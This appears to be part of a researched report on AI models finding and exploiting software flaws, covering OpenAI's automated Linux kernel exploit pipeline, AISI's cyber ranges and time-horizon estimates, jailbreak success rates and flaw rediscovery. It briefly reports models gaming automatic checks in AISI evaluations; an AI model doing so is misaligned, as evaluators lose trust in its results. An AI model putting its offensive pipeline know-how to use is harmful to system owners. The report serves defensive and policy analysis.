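In mid-October 2026, OpenAI's Cyber team made a much larger attempt, running an automated pipeline against the latest Linux kernel, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*. The target machines ran the standard desktop version of a common Linux distribution with its usual protections on. OpenAI didn't name the model at first, but ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* identifies it as GPT-6 Cyber, which the company unveiled on 5 November.

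The run went as follows:

1. A group of AI agents picked out the parts of the kernel that ordinary users can reach and that matter for security. That left about 7% of the code, or 2.8 million lines.
2. Other agents read this code and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours.
3. A third group tried to trigger each one in an isolated virtual machine. In 30 hours, they reproduced 1,724 of them (74.7%).
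4. Exploit-writing agents took the most promising flaws and produced 1,169 working root exploits, plus 291 demonstrations of information leaks.
5. OpenAI grouped the root exploits that relied on the same flaw and counted 948 distinct flaws.
6. Agents wrote a patch for each of these. Human researchers check every exploit and patch before OpenAI sends anything to the kernel's maintainers.

The fourth step matters most for the exploitation assumption. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI trova 948 vulnerabilità in Linux con un nuovo modello AI* reports that the agents had classed 1,238 of the reproduced findings as routes to root, and the 1,169 exploits amount to 94% of that figure. If exploitation were still the hard part, far more of the findings should have failed at this step. The agents had already set aside findings that looked less useful, which inflates this percentage, but the root exploits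 still amount to 68% of all reproduced findings, including duplicates.

It is less clear whether the 584 candidates that the agents couldn't reproduce are real bugs. Punto Informatico calls them false positives, but TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that only 3% of them came from mistaken analysis by the model. If that is right, many could be real bugs that the agents couldn't trigger on the test machines, perhaps because the machines lacked a particular device.

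### What an exploit cost

The October run used $1,213,430 in prepaid API credits for OpenAI's models, or $1,280 for each of the 948 distinct flaws. That covers both finding and exploiting the flaws, but not the salaries of the people who built the pipeline and checked its results.

OpenAI also ran the pipeline on an adapted version of Google's kernelCTF, a programme that pays researchers for exploits against a hardened Linux kernel with less code exposed to attack. In 112 hours, the agents produced 21 privilege escalation exploits and 25 demonstrations of information leaks for $32,936. In an earlier run in July, the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model produced 166 root exploits for $513,690, according to ENTER.CO's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news article.

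| Run | API credits | Root exploits | Cost per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol | $513,690 | 166 | $3,095 |
| October 2026, standard desktop system | $1,213,430 | 948 | $1,280 |
| Hardened kernel, adapted from kernelCTF | $32,936 | 21 | $1,568 |

The price fell by nearly 60% between July and October. Better models probably account for some of the drop, but OpenAI may also have improved the pipeline, and these totals don't measure the two effects separately. The Hacker News (2026) reported that in June OpenAI had announced just 24 privilege escalation exploits for the Linux kernel.

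The hardened kernel is a rough test of whether mitigations still make exploits much harder to build. An exploit for it cost only about 23% more than one for the standard system, a trivial difference for an attacker with any budget. Still, 21 exploits are a small sample, and cost per exploit is only one measure of what hardening does. A kernel with less exposed code should also have fewer flaws to exploit, however much computing an attacker has. Measuring that benefit would require running the pipeline on both kernels until it found nothing new.

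KernelCTF itself accepted 26 confirmed zero-day privilege escalation exploits in 2026, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI's pipeline produced 21 in under five days, but the two counts aren't fully comparable. The 26 had passed Google's checks on Google's own system, while the 21 ran on OpenAI's adaptation of it and Google hadn't accepted them. Some of the people behind the 26 may also have used AI.

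OpenAI also compared its costs with the prizes that hacking contests pay for a Linux privilege escalation exploit. Pwn2Own has paid $20,000 and TyphoonPWN $70,000. At those prices, the 948 October exploits would be worth between $18.9 million and $66.3 million. Nobody offered OpenAI that money, and contests buy only a few exploits a year, at prices that reflect their rarity. They would run out of money or cut their prizes long before buying all 948. The estimate of $1.5 million for the 21 kernelCTF exploits, or about $71,000 each, is more realistic, but it still depends on Google accepting all of them. The comparison is more useful for pricing a single exploit, because an attacker who wants only one doesn't need to worry about flooding the market.

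### How far to trust the numbers

All of these results come from OpenAI, which sells the model. TechRadar thought that OpenAI's account read like "guerilla marketing", but added that the results couldn't be ignored. There is some outside confirmation, since kernel developers had patched 61 of the 948 flaws by the time OpenAI finished its analysis. Those patches show that the bugs were real, but not that OpenAI's exploits for them work. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote on 8 November that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true". As ITPro quotes him, he was commenting on AI-related fixes in general, not on these exploits.

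OpenAI found one serious error in its own results. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful root exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them had reached root through a different unknown flaw from the one assigned. The mistake would hardly matter to an attacker, since the exploits worked, but a developer who applied the accompanying patch would fix the assigned flaw and leave the one the exploit used. The error would also distort any count of distinct flaws. OpenAI tightened the agents' instructions and added an independent check that each exploit uses the right flaw. Help Net Security doesn't give an error rate for the October run, which followed these changes.

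The claim that the agents invented new methods is harder to judge. In a sample of 166 exploits, OpenAI's researchers identified ten techniques that neither they nor the outside specialists they consulted had seen before. According to ENTER.CO, five of the techniques were data-only, so protections against redirected control flow wouldn't stop them. But OpenAI didn't publish the details. The sample size also matches the number of exploits from July, so the techniques may have come from the older model.

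STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* (2026) gives a more modest account of AI from someone who writes exploits for a living. One of the security company's researchers used AI while preparing a Linux exploit for this year's TyphoonPWN contest. It helped find the flaw, trigger it and improve the timing the exploit depended on. AI was useful for trying things quickly but weak at reasoning, with "clear blind spots", and human judgement remained crucial for the fine-tuning. This is one person's experience from July, with one exploit that had to work reliably in front of judges. OpenAI's pipeline could fail on hundreds of flaws and still produce working exploits, and its totals don't measure how reliably each exploit works on machines other than its own.

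Even so, the exploitation assumption now looks weak against attackers who already have an account on a Linux machine. OpenAI's researchers advise treating such an account on an unpatched system as "functionally equivalent to root access for a well-resourced threat actor". The advice fits their results if the attacker has a comparable model. It doesn't extend to attackers who haven't yet got into the machine. The kernel's defences held against such attackers in Anthropic's tests.

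When an exploit costs about $1,300, the lack of a public one is a poor reason for administrators to delay a patch. Cheaper exploits can also help developers. The Linux kernel documentation describes working exploits as "extremely helpful" in reports of flaws, and an exploit can resolve doubts that remain after reading the code. Carlini and colleagues say they might have dismissed the FreeBSD flaw from the source code alone, because they would have expected a stack canary to prevent its exploitation.

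## How fast the capability is advancing in controlled tests

OpenAI's Linux exploits got much cheaper between July and October 2026, but two runs by one company are too few to establish a trend. Researchers need to give the same tasks to many models over a longer period. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests models before their release, does this and publishes its estimates.

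### Estimating a time horizon

AISI expresses its results as a cyber time horizon, the length of security task that a model completes at a stated success rate. The length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes. An estimate requires four steps:

1. Researchers collect tasks of very different lengths and time human experts on them.
2. They run a model several times on each task and record how often it succeeds.
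3. They fit a curve that relates the success rate to the length of the task. Success usually becomes rarer as tasks get longer.
4. They read off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The usual choice is a logistic curve, on which each doubling of the task's length lowers the logarithm of the odds of success by the same amount, b. If H₅₀ is the 50% horizon and p is the chance of success on a task of length L, then:

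ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log₂(H₅₀ / L)

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and b is 0.7. For an 80% chance of success, the left side is ln 4, or about 1.4, so the task has to be two doublings shorter, or a quarter as long. The model's 80% horizon is therefore about 1 hour.

If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Over a year, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d).

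In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every 8 months at both success rates. In February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, when reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, appeared. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than even the faster trend predicted, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI couldn't tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a new trend.

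Over two years, a one-hour horizon would grow to 8 hours at the first estimated rate and to 34 hours at the second. Adding a few strong models or starting the trend line at a later date can sharply change its slope, so the revision doesn't mean that progress nearly doubled in speed in three months.

Lyptus Research independently estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, using 291 tasks and ten human experts. This is between AISI's two figures. METR, a nonprofit research group, found a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering, so the fast pace doesn't seem limited to security tasks.

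| Estimate | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Security | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Security | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research | Security | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR | Software engineering | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

Ten experts is a small sample, and a different ten might have been much faster or slower. This affects the horizon itself more than the doubling time. If these experts took twice as long as typical experts on every task, every model's horizon would come out twice as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time would be wrong only if the error varied with task length. That could happen, because long tasks are the most expensive to time and researchers can't repeat them often.

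### How much the token budget matters

Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens (pieces of text, often a few characters long) that a model can use in one attempt, and the cap can greatly change the result. Lyptus measured a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours for one model with a small budget and 10.5 hours for the same model with a larger one. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, the horizon would take about ten months to grow by that much.

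AISI's trend is based on a cap of 2.5 million tokens, which helps compare models on equal terms but is low for an attacker. When GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model from November, broke into AISI's hardest test network, its median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. At that average price, 2.5 million tokens would cost less than $6.

The token cap also affects how fast models appear to improve, as AISI found when it raised the limits. In work with the security company Irregular, AISI concluded that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do. If newer models make better use of extra tokens than older ones did, a fixed low cap will make progress look slower than it is.

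By May 2026 this method was close to its limit, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in the suite, even under the cap. Without failures, a fitted curve can't show where success becomes unlikely. If a model solves everything up to ten hours, its horizon could be 20 hours or 200. Help Net Security reports that without the cap, AISI could no longer have calculated horizons reliably.

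### Attacks on simulated networks

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also describes AISI's suite of 95 shorter capture-the-flag tasks, in four tiers of difficulty. In each task, the model has to break into something to find hidden text. No model could complete the expert-tier tasks before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them.

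Each exercise tests a particular skill, but a real intruder has to combine dozens of steps across several machines. To test whether models can do this, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack safely. One range, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Another, Cooling Tower, involves a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment.

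Long chains are difficult because a small chance of failure at each step compounds. If the 32 steps of The Last Ones were independent and the model had one try at each, it would need a 98.4% success rate per step to finish 60% of its attempts. In practice a model can retry a failed step, so its ability to recover from mistakes matters as much as its success rate on any one step.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step hacking test from AISI. An early version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10. The later version was also the first model to finish another test, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in none. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, and success rates were still rising at that limit, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack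 In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

Each model made only ten attempts, so the difference between 3 and 6 successes could easily be luck. The results are better evidence that models had become able to finish such attacks than that any one model was best. AISI also made The Last Ones easier in one important respect by deliberately leaving a way in.

### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has no such route. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. AISI's 1 December post, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), reported that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run.

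Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes the range as a company with corporate, management and research networks, each with its own installation of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software on the machines looks for attacks. The model starts on a Linux machine with access to the network but no login details. It has to recover the password hash of the main administrator account in the research network. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and an intruder can use this kind in place of the password for some Windows logins.

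The models had this goal but no hints or Internet access. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The work involved network protocols, cryptography and operating system internals. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
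| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The "five hours" in many headlines refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are much stronger evidence than 6 in 10. If its true success rate were 78%, it would have had only about a 5% chance of succeeding every time. It was also nearly three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released less than three months earlier. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

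The most important caveat is that AISI had misconfigured the range's router, so the models could fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network. This let them reach protected services and the servers that manage accounts without first taking over any outward-facing machines. AISI described this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise", as quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The runs therefore tested what an intruder can do after getting in, and didn't show that the models could have got in from outside.

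AISI also disabled Windows's virtualization-based security, which uses a hypervisor to keep secrets out of reach even of the Windows kernel, because it didn't work well on machines that were themselves virtual. One of its features, Credential Guard, protects logged-in users' password hashes but not the database of hashes on the servers that manage accounts, so it would have closed some routes to the goal but not all. The machines also lacked patches from September 2026 onwards, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so a model could have used flaws that a well-run company would already have fixed.

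Detection software ran automatically on the network, but there was no security team, human or AI, to investigate alerts or disconnect machines. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were also off. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. It also lacked real users and the forgotten old systems that real companies accumulate. The lack of these two probably made the attack harder, since intruders often get in by deceiving an employee or finding an old server that nobody maintains.

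The Jakarta Post reports that AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a reasonable description of the models' skill, because a larger budget, better supporting software or human guidance could improve the results, and AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. But 12 out of 12 isn't a minimum success rate against real companies, because the router error and the lack of defenders made the task easier.

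Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, takes a similar view. He doesn't think the test proves that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. Many of those networks are less secure than Zero Energy, so his estimate doesn't depend on the models repeating their perfect record.

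### Tests of finding and exploiting flaws

AISI's ranges mainly test how well a model moves through a network. Other tests focus on individual flaws, so they are more relevant to system software.

CyberGym gives an agent a program's source code and a description of a known flaw, and the agent must produce an input that triggers the flaw. The input has to crash the old version of the program but not the fixed one. This resembles the reproduction stage of OpenAI's Linux pipeline. The test doesn't require the agent to find an unknown flaw or to gain any control over the program.

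ExploitGym gives an agent an input that triggers a known flaw, and the agent must turn it into a working exploit. The targets include the Linux kernel and V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, so ExploitGym is the better of the two tests of the exploitation assumption. NeuralTrust, a company that sells security products for AI, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym and 100% on ExploitBench, another test of exploit development.

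A perfect score on known flaws is hard to interpret because a model may have read about them during training. OpenAI's *path to astra* raises this concern about ExploitBench and describes another test with 20 newer flaws in V8. Newer flaws reduce the problem only until they enter the training data.

Irregular's FrontierCyber test gives the model a current commercial software or hardware product and a security goal that the testers can verify. The test doesn't use known or planted flaws, and nobody has worked out a route to the goal beforehand. Of these tests, it is the closest to a real attack on system software, because the model must both find and exploit the flaws.

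Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30% of the medium ones, compared with 15%. It solved none of the challenges in Elite, the hardest category, and had no success against fully hardened targets. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well on the medium challenges as on the easy ones, which suggests that the labels only roughly indicate how hard a challenge is for a model.

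The failures on hardened targets are consistent with OpenAI's October work, which included root exploits for a hardened Linux kernel, because OpenAI used a model built for security work and an elaborate pipeline, and could concentrate its computing on one target. The October work indicates what a well-funded team can achieve against a product it has chosen to attack, but FrontierCyber is a better guide to what a general-purpose model can do with an unfamiliar product.

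### How far open-weight models lag behind

Mythos Preview and the Astra models are closed, meaning their developers run them and customers send in requests. The developers can refuse requests, watch for suspicious behaviour and close accounts. These controls don't work with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters, run it on their own hardware and retrain it to stop it refusing, and the developer can't take back the downloaded copies.

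The lag between closed and open-weight models limits how long defenders have before everyone can use a given capability. In tests published in mid-2026, AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on security tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. If the length of the tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means the best open-weight models can handle tasks about a third to just over half as long as the best closed models can.

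OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. If the lag holds, an open-weight model with similar skills should appear between January and April 2027. Haigh, who uses a slightly shorter range of 4 to 6 months, also expects this during 2027. The forecast is uncertain because the lag is an average over a few models and individual releases vary. In July, for example, AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, a new Chinese open-weight model, still trailed the leading closed US models.

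If a closed model finds a flaw soon after its release and the fix takes eight months to reach most machines, other people will probably be able to find the same flaw with an open-weight model while many machines are still vulnerable. The 135 days that Carlini and colleagues allow for disclosure are about four and a half months, which is already close to the short end of the lag between closed and open-weight models.

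Defenders may have less time than this, because attackers can also misuse closed models. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get round a model's safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but about one in twelve still succeeded. However, selected defenders sometimes get a closed model before its general release, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview, and the lag doesn't include this head start.

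### Limits of the tests

AISI can no longer use its existing tests to measure how fast the best models are improving. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but both Astra models solved it every time, so the test can compare those two only by time and cost. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI's forecasts for the year had already been too low several times, even though it kept raising them. These errors are evidence of fast progress, but they can't be used to calculate a doubling time.

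The choice of tasks also affects the results. Evaluators need tasks with a clear goal, an answer that software can check and a reasonable cost per attempt. Models are likely to do best on such tasks, partly because developers can train them on similar ones. A real intruder often has to decide what is worth stealing, with incomplete information and no signal that an attempt has worked. A horizon of ten hours on test tasks may therefore correspond to a much shorter one in ordinary security work.

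Automatic checking can also give a model credit when it hasn't done the task as intended. AISI found this kind of cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Reviewers can catch it by reading the records of each run, but this becomes harder as runs get longer. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy produced and processed tens of millions of tokens, far more than a person could check closely.

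The largest gap in the tests is that they had no active defenders. During a 15-hour run, a security team would have many chances to notice failed experiments and disconnect the attacker's machine. A model that has to avoid detection might have to work more slowly or give up its most productive methods. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between Zero Energy's networks and to test models from both outside and inside, which would correct the router error. Measuring how the models cope with defenders would require adding a team that can respond to their attacks.

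## How many flaws remain, and how often different searchers find the same ones

Better tools for finding flaws can make a kernel safer or easier to attack, depending partly on how many flaws it contains. If it has a few dozen, developers with the same tools as attackers can find and fix nearly all of them, but if it has tens of thousands, they can fix hundreds and hardly reduce an attacker's chance of finding one.

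Security researchers were debating this long before language models could read code. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), the security engineer Eric Rescorla asked whether finding flaws was making software any better. He measured how often people reported flaws in particular versions of operating systems, such as Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, as those versions aged. Reports should have become rarer if the flaws were running out, but he couldn't rule out that the rate had stayed the same. Publishing a flaw also creates risk, because attackers learn about it and target machines whose owners haven't installed the fix. Rescorla therefore argued that the benefit of a fix depends on how likely attackers were to find the flaw anyway.

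In a 2014 article in *The Atlantic*, Schneier considered whether American intelligence agencies should keep the flaws they find for spying or have them fixed. He thought flaws were plentiful, so American and Chinese agencies would mostly find different ones, and fixing the flaws one side found would do little to stop the other. He still favoured fixing them, because some flaws are much easier to find than others, and when one person finds a flaw, someone else often finds it at about the same time. His example was Heartbleed, which went unreported for two years until two groups found it independently within days of each other.

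Later that year Dan Geer, the security chief of a venture capital firm that serves US intelligence agencies, gave a speech called *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*. He proposed that the US government buy every flaw on the market by outbidding everyone else tenfold, and then publish them all. The plan makes sense only if flaws are sparse. Geer noted that removing one flaw is a real improvement if there are six, but nobody would notice if there were six thousand.

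A simple model puts numbers on this. Suppose an attacker needs only one flaw and has the same chance p of finding each of the N flaws in a program. The chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a searcher has a 10% chance of finding each of 6 flaws, independently of the others, the chance of finding at least one is 47%, and fixing one flaw cuts it to 41%. With 6,000 flaws and a 0.1% chance of finding each, the chance of finding at least one is 99.8%. Fixing 948 of those flaws, as many as OpenAI exploited in Linux, only cuts it to 99.4%.

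The model leaves out Schneier's point that some flaws are easier to find. Suppose instead that the attacker has a 0.5% chance of finding each of 900 flaws and a 0.001% chance of finding each of the other 5,100. The attacker's chance of finding at least one flaw is 99% at first, but fixing the 900 easy flaws cuts it to 5%. So fixing flaws can help a lot even when thousands remain, if developers fix the ones attackers would have found. The benefit may not last, because a better tool raises the attacker's chance of finding the rest.

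### Whether old code runs out of flaws

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter looked for signs that the number of undiscovered flaws in OpenBSD was shrinking. They studied 15 versions over seven and a half years and traced each of 140 reported flaws to the version that introduced it. About 62% were already in the first version studied. Reports of these old flaws became rarer over time, so the old code seemed to become more secure. The improvement was slow, since half of the old flaws survived for at least 2.6 years.

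Reports can fall because few flaws are left, or because people have already found the ones their methods can detect. The TCP flaw that Mythos Preview found was in OpenBSD for most of the study period and for twenty years afterwards. The Hacker News reported in June that OpenAI's models had found a 23-year-old use-after-free error in another part of the same kernel. Two flaws don't overturn a statistical trend, but a fall in reported flaws is weak evidence of how many remain unreported.

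New code also keeps adding flaws. In the OpenBSD study, later versions introduced 38% of the reported flaws, and the highest density in new code was 0.033 reported flaws per thousand lines. OpenAI's October run on Linux found about 0.34 root flaws per thousand lines, ten times as many. The comparison is rough, because Linux is a different system and OpenAI's agents had picked out the code most exposed to attack. Still, the older counts may well leave out most of the flaws.

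### The rising cost of each new flaw

In *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (2020), Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk measured how much more computing power it takes to find additional flaws. They tested almost 300 open-source programs with two fuzzers, using over four years of processor time. Doubling the number of machines let a fuzzer find the same flaws in half the time, but each additional flaw found in the same time might require doubling the number of machines again.

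Flaws differ greatly in how likely a random input is to trigger them. If one input in 2 triggers a program's easiest flaw, one in 4 triggers the next, one in 8 the next, and so on, a fuzzer will probably have found around ten flaws after about 1,000 inputs. The eleventh takes about 2,000 inputs and the twentieth about a million. Anyone else who runs the same fuzzer for a similar time will therefore find nearly the same flaws, and finding new ones takes many more inputs.

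This pattern would favour developers. Once they had searched their own code thoroughly and fixed what they found, an attacker with the same tool would have to spend many times as much to find anything new. The same should be true of an AI model that people run repeatedly with the same instructions, because the flaws it is most likely to detect will turn up first.

A better model changes those likelihoods, though. Developers spent the three months between OpenAI's July and October runs hardening the Linux kernel, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 扫描 Linux 内核发现 948 个可提权漏洞，2308 个候选问题中有 1724 个成功复现*, a Chinese news article. The October run still exploited 5.7 times as many flaws for 2.4 times the money. If the tools had stayed the same and each additional flaw had cost more to find, it should have exploited less than 2.4 times as many.

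The search was also the cheaper part of the October run. Reading the code and listing 2,308 possible flaws cost $316,500, or about $137 each, while developing the exploits cost $775,900. These totals don't show whether the agents were running out of new flaws when the search ended after 12 hours. A plot of discoveries over time would show this and would be the closest equivalent to Böhme and Falk's measurements.

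A model that reasons about code can also use one flaw to look for similar ones, which an ordinary fuzzer can't do, so one discovery may make the next easier. This can't continue forever in code that doesn't change, and a model of fixed ability will probably need more effort to find each new flaw eventually. But each better model can start on flaws that were too hard for the last one, and both attackers and developers can use it.

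### Estimating the total from the overlap

When two people search the same code, the overlap between their results can help estimate how many flaws neither has found. Ecologists use this method to count fish. They mark the fish they catch, release them, and see how many marked ones appear in a second catch. For flaws, the formula is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of flaws each person found, m is the number both found, and N is the estimated total.

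Suppose Ana finds 40 flaws in a program and Ben finds 30, including 12 of Ana's. Ben found 30% of Ana's flaws. If he was equally good at finding the ones she missed, his 30 flaws are about 30% of the total, so there are about 100. Together they found 58 different flaws, so about 42 remain undiscovered. The estimate is very uncertain when the overlap is small. With only 2 shared flaws, the estimated total would be 600; with 3, it would be 400.

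The formula assumes that Ben is no more likely to find the flaws Ana found than the ones she missed, but some flaws are easier for everyone to find. Suppose a program has 20 easy flaws and 80 hard ones, and each person finds 90% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones. Each finds 22 flaws, and they have about 16 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 30 flaws instead of 100. Shared tools also make the formula underestimate the total, because two people who ask the same model to examine the same file will often get the same answer.

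Other errors make the estimate too high. If Ana and Ben agree to search different files, they will find few of the same flaws, even if there are few flaws in total. They may also describe the same flaw so differently that nobody notices the match.

### What the October run suggests about Linux

OpenAI's October run provides a large set of flaws to compare with other people's findings. Developers had patched 61 root flaws by the end of the company's ten-day analysis, another 43 had patches in staging, and people were publicly reporting and discussing 299 more, according to Help Net Security. These 403 flaws are 43% of the total.

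The flaws that were patched or discussed count as overlap only if someone other than OpenAI found them. Help Net Security doesn't specify who reported them, but Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) describes the patches and discussions as the Linux developers' own progress during the analysis, and says OpenAI sent its hundreds of reports after the run. TechRadar also treats the counts as a sign that not all of the flaws were new. The counts therefore probably reflect other people's discoveries, although OpenAI may have sent a few urgent reports before the ten days ended.

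On that reading, n₁ is 948 and m is 403, but n₂, the total number of root flaws that other people had found in the same code, is missing. The count of Linux CVEs can't replace it, because most CVEs don't give anyone root. So the formula can give N only as a multiple of n₂, about 2.35 times. If, hypothetically, other people had found 1,000 root flaws, the estimated total would be about 2,350.

The overlap suggests that others had found roughly 43% of all root flaws in the code OpenAI searched, assuming OpenAI's 948 were a fair sample. The true share is likely lower, and the number of remaining flaws higher, because many of the other searchers were presumably using AI models too, perhaps including OpenAI's, and the easiest flaws probably appeared in everyone's results. OpenAI had found 545 root flaws that nobody else had publicly reported.

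### How long a flaw stays secret

The secrecy assumption depends on how soon a second person finds the same flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND studied more than 200 zero-day exploits in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). The flaws and their exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years from first discovery to public disclosure. Ablon and Bogart estimated that other people would find and disclose about 5.7% of a collection of zero-days within a year.

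Trey Herr, Schneier and Christopher Morris found a higher rate of rediscovery in *Taking Stock* (2017). They examined over 4,300 flaws in software such as browsers and Android, and estimated that 15% to 20% of them had at least two independent discoverers within a year. For Android alone, the figure reached 20% within 90 days.

The two studies looked at different kinds of flaws. RAND's came with working exploits that their owners had reason to keep secret, while Herr, Schneier and Morris used flaws that people had reported to developers, which were probably easier to find. Neither team could count cases in which the second finder kept quiet. But on RAND's figures, keeping a flaw private for a few months looked fairly safe, since the chance of someone else finding and disclosing it during the 135 days that Carlini and colleagues allow would have been only about 2%.

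By May 2026, Torvalds was complaining of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools" in reports to the Linux security team, as quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. Members of the team spent their time forwarding reports or telling people that a flaw had been fixed a week or a month earlier. The team's private mailing list made the duplication worse because the people sending reports couldn't see each other's.

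The Linux kernel's reporting guide states that AI-found bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the revised guide keeps this observation and that developers now handle most fixes for such bugs in public.

Different searchers found the same flaw in two Linux cases. The Czech news item *Linus Torvalds si stěžuje na záplavu AI hlášení v bezpečnostním mailing listu*, from Root.cz, describes a flaw called DirtyDecrypt that someone found independently after developers had fixed it on 25 April. Later in the year, Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws and reports them to developers, accidentally sent several reports to a public Linux mailing list. Developers had received a report of one of those flaws from another source the week before,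 according to Root.cz's *Zero Day Initiative omylem zveřejnil nezáplatované chyby jádra v LKML*.

Rediscovery can rise sharply just because more people are searching. If each searcher has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw in a month, the chance that at least one of ten independent searchers finds it is about 10%. With 300 searchers, it is 95%. Real searchers are less independent than this because they share tools, which makes them more likely to find, and to miss, the same flaws. That would fit the kernel team's experience of several people reporting the same bug on the same day.

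Torvalds concluded that AI-found bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret". This seems right for flaws that anyone can find with a widely available model. If five researchers report a flaw on the same day, an attacker with the same tool could easily have found it too. But duplicate reports make rediscovery look more common than it is, because a busy security team notices them more than flaws that only one person reports. The kernel security team hasn't published a rediscovery rate to compare with the older studies.

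The October run suggests that secrecy depends on which tool found the flaw. Other people had apparently found 43% of OpenAI's root flaws by the tenth day, a much larger overlap than in either older study. They may have found some of those flaws months earlier, so 43% isn't a ten-day rediscovery rate. The other 545 flaws did not appear in public discussions, and OpenAI had found them with a model it hadn't yet released. Some attackers may have known about them and said nothing. Other attackers would be more likely to find them once they had a similarly capable model, so the secrecy assumption still partly holds for the hardest flaws, but for a shorter time.

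### Linux flaws per release

If searchers were using up the supply of flaws in Linux, they should eventually find fewer in each release. In August 2026, Kroah-Hartman published a chart of the number of CVEs fixed in each release. News reports give slightly different approximate figures from the chart. The table compares those in Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* and Mynavi News' *Linuxカーネルで修正される脆弱性が急増、1リリース2000件に迫る* (2026).

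| Linux release | CVEs fixed, per Tom's Hardware | CVEs fixed, per Mynavi News |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9 to 6.19 | About 500 each through much of the 6.x series | About 500 each |
| 7.0 | Over 1,000 | About 1,250 |
| 7.2 | Over 1,500 | Close to 2,000 |

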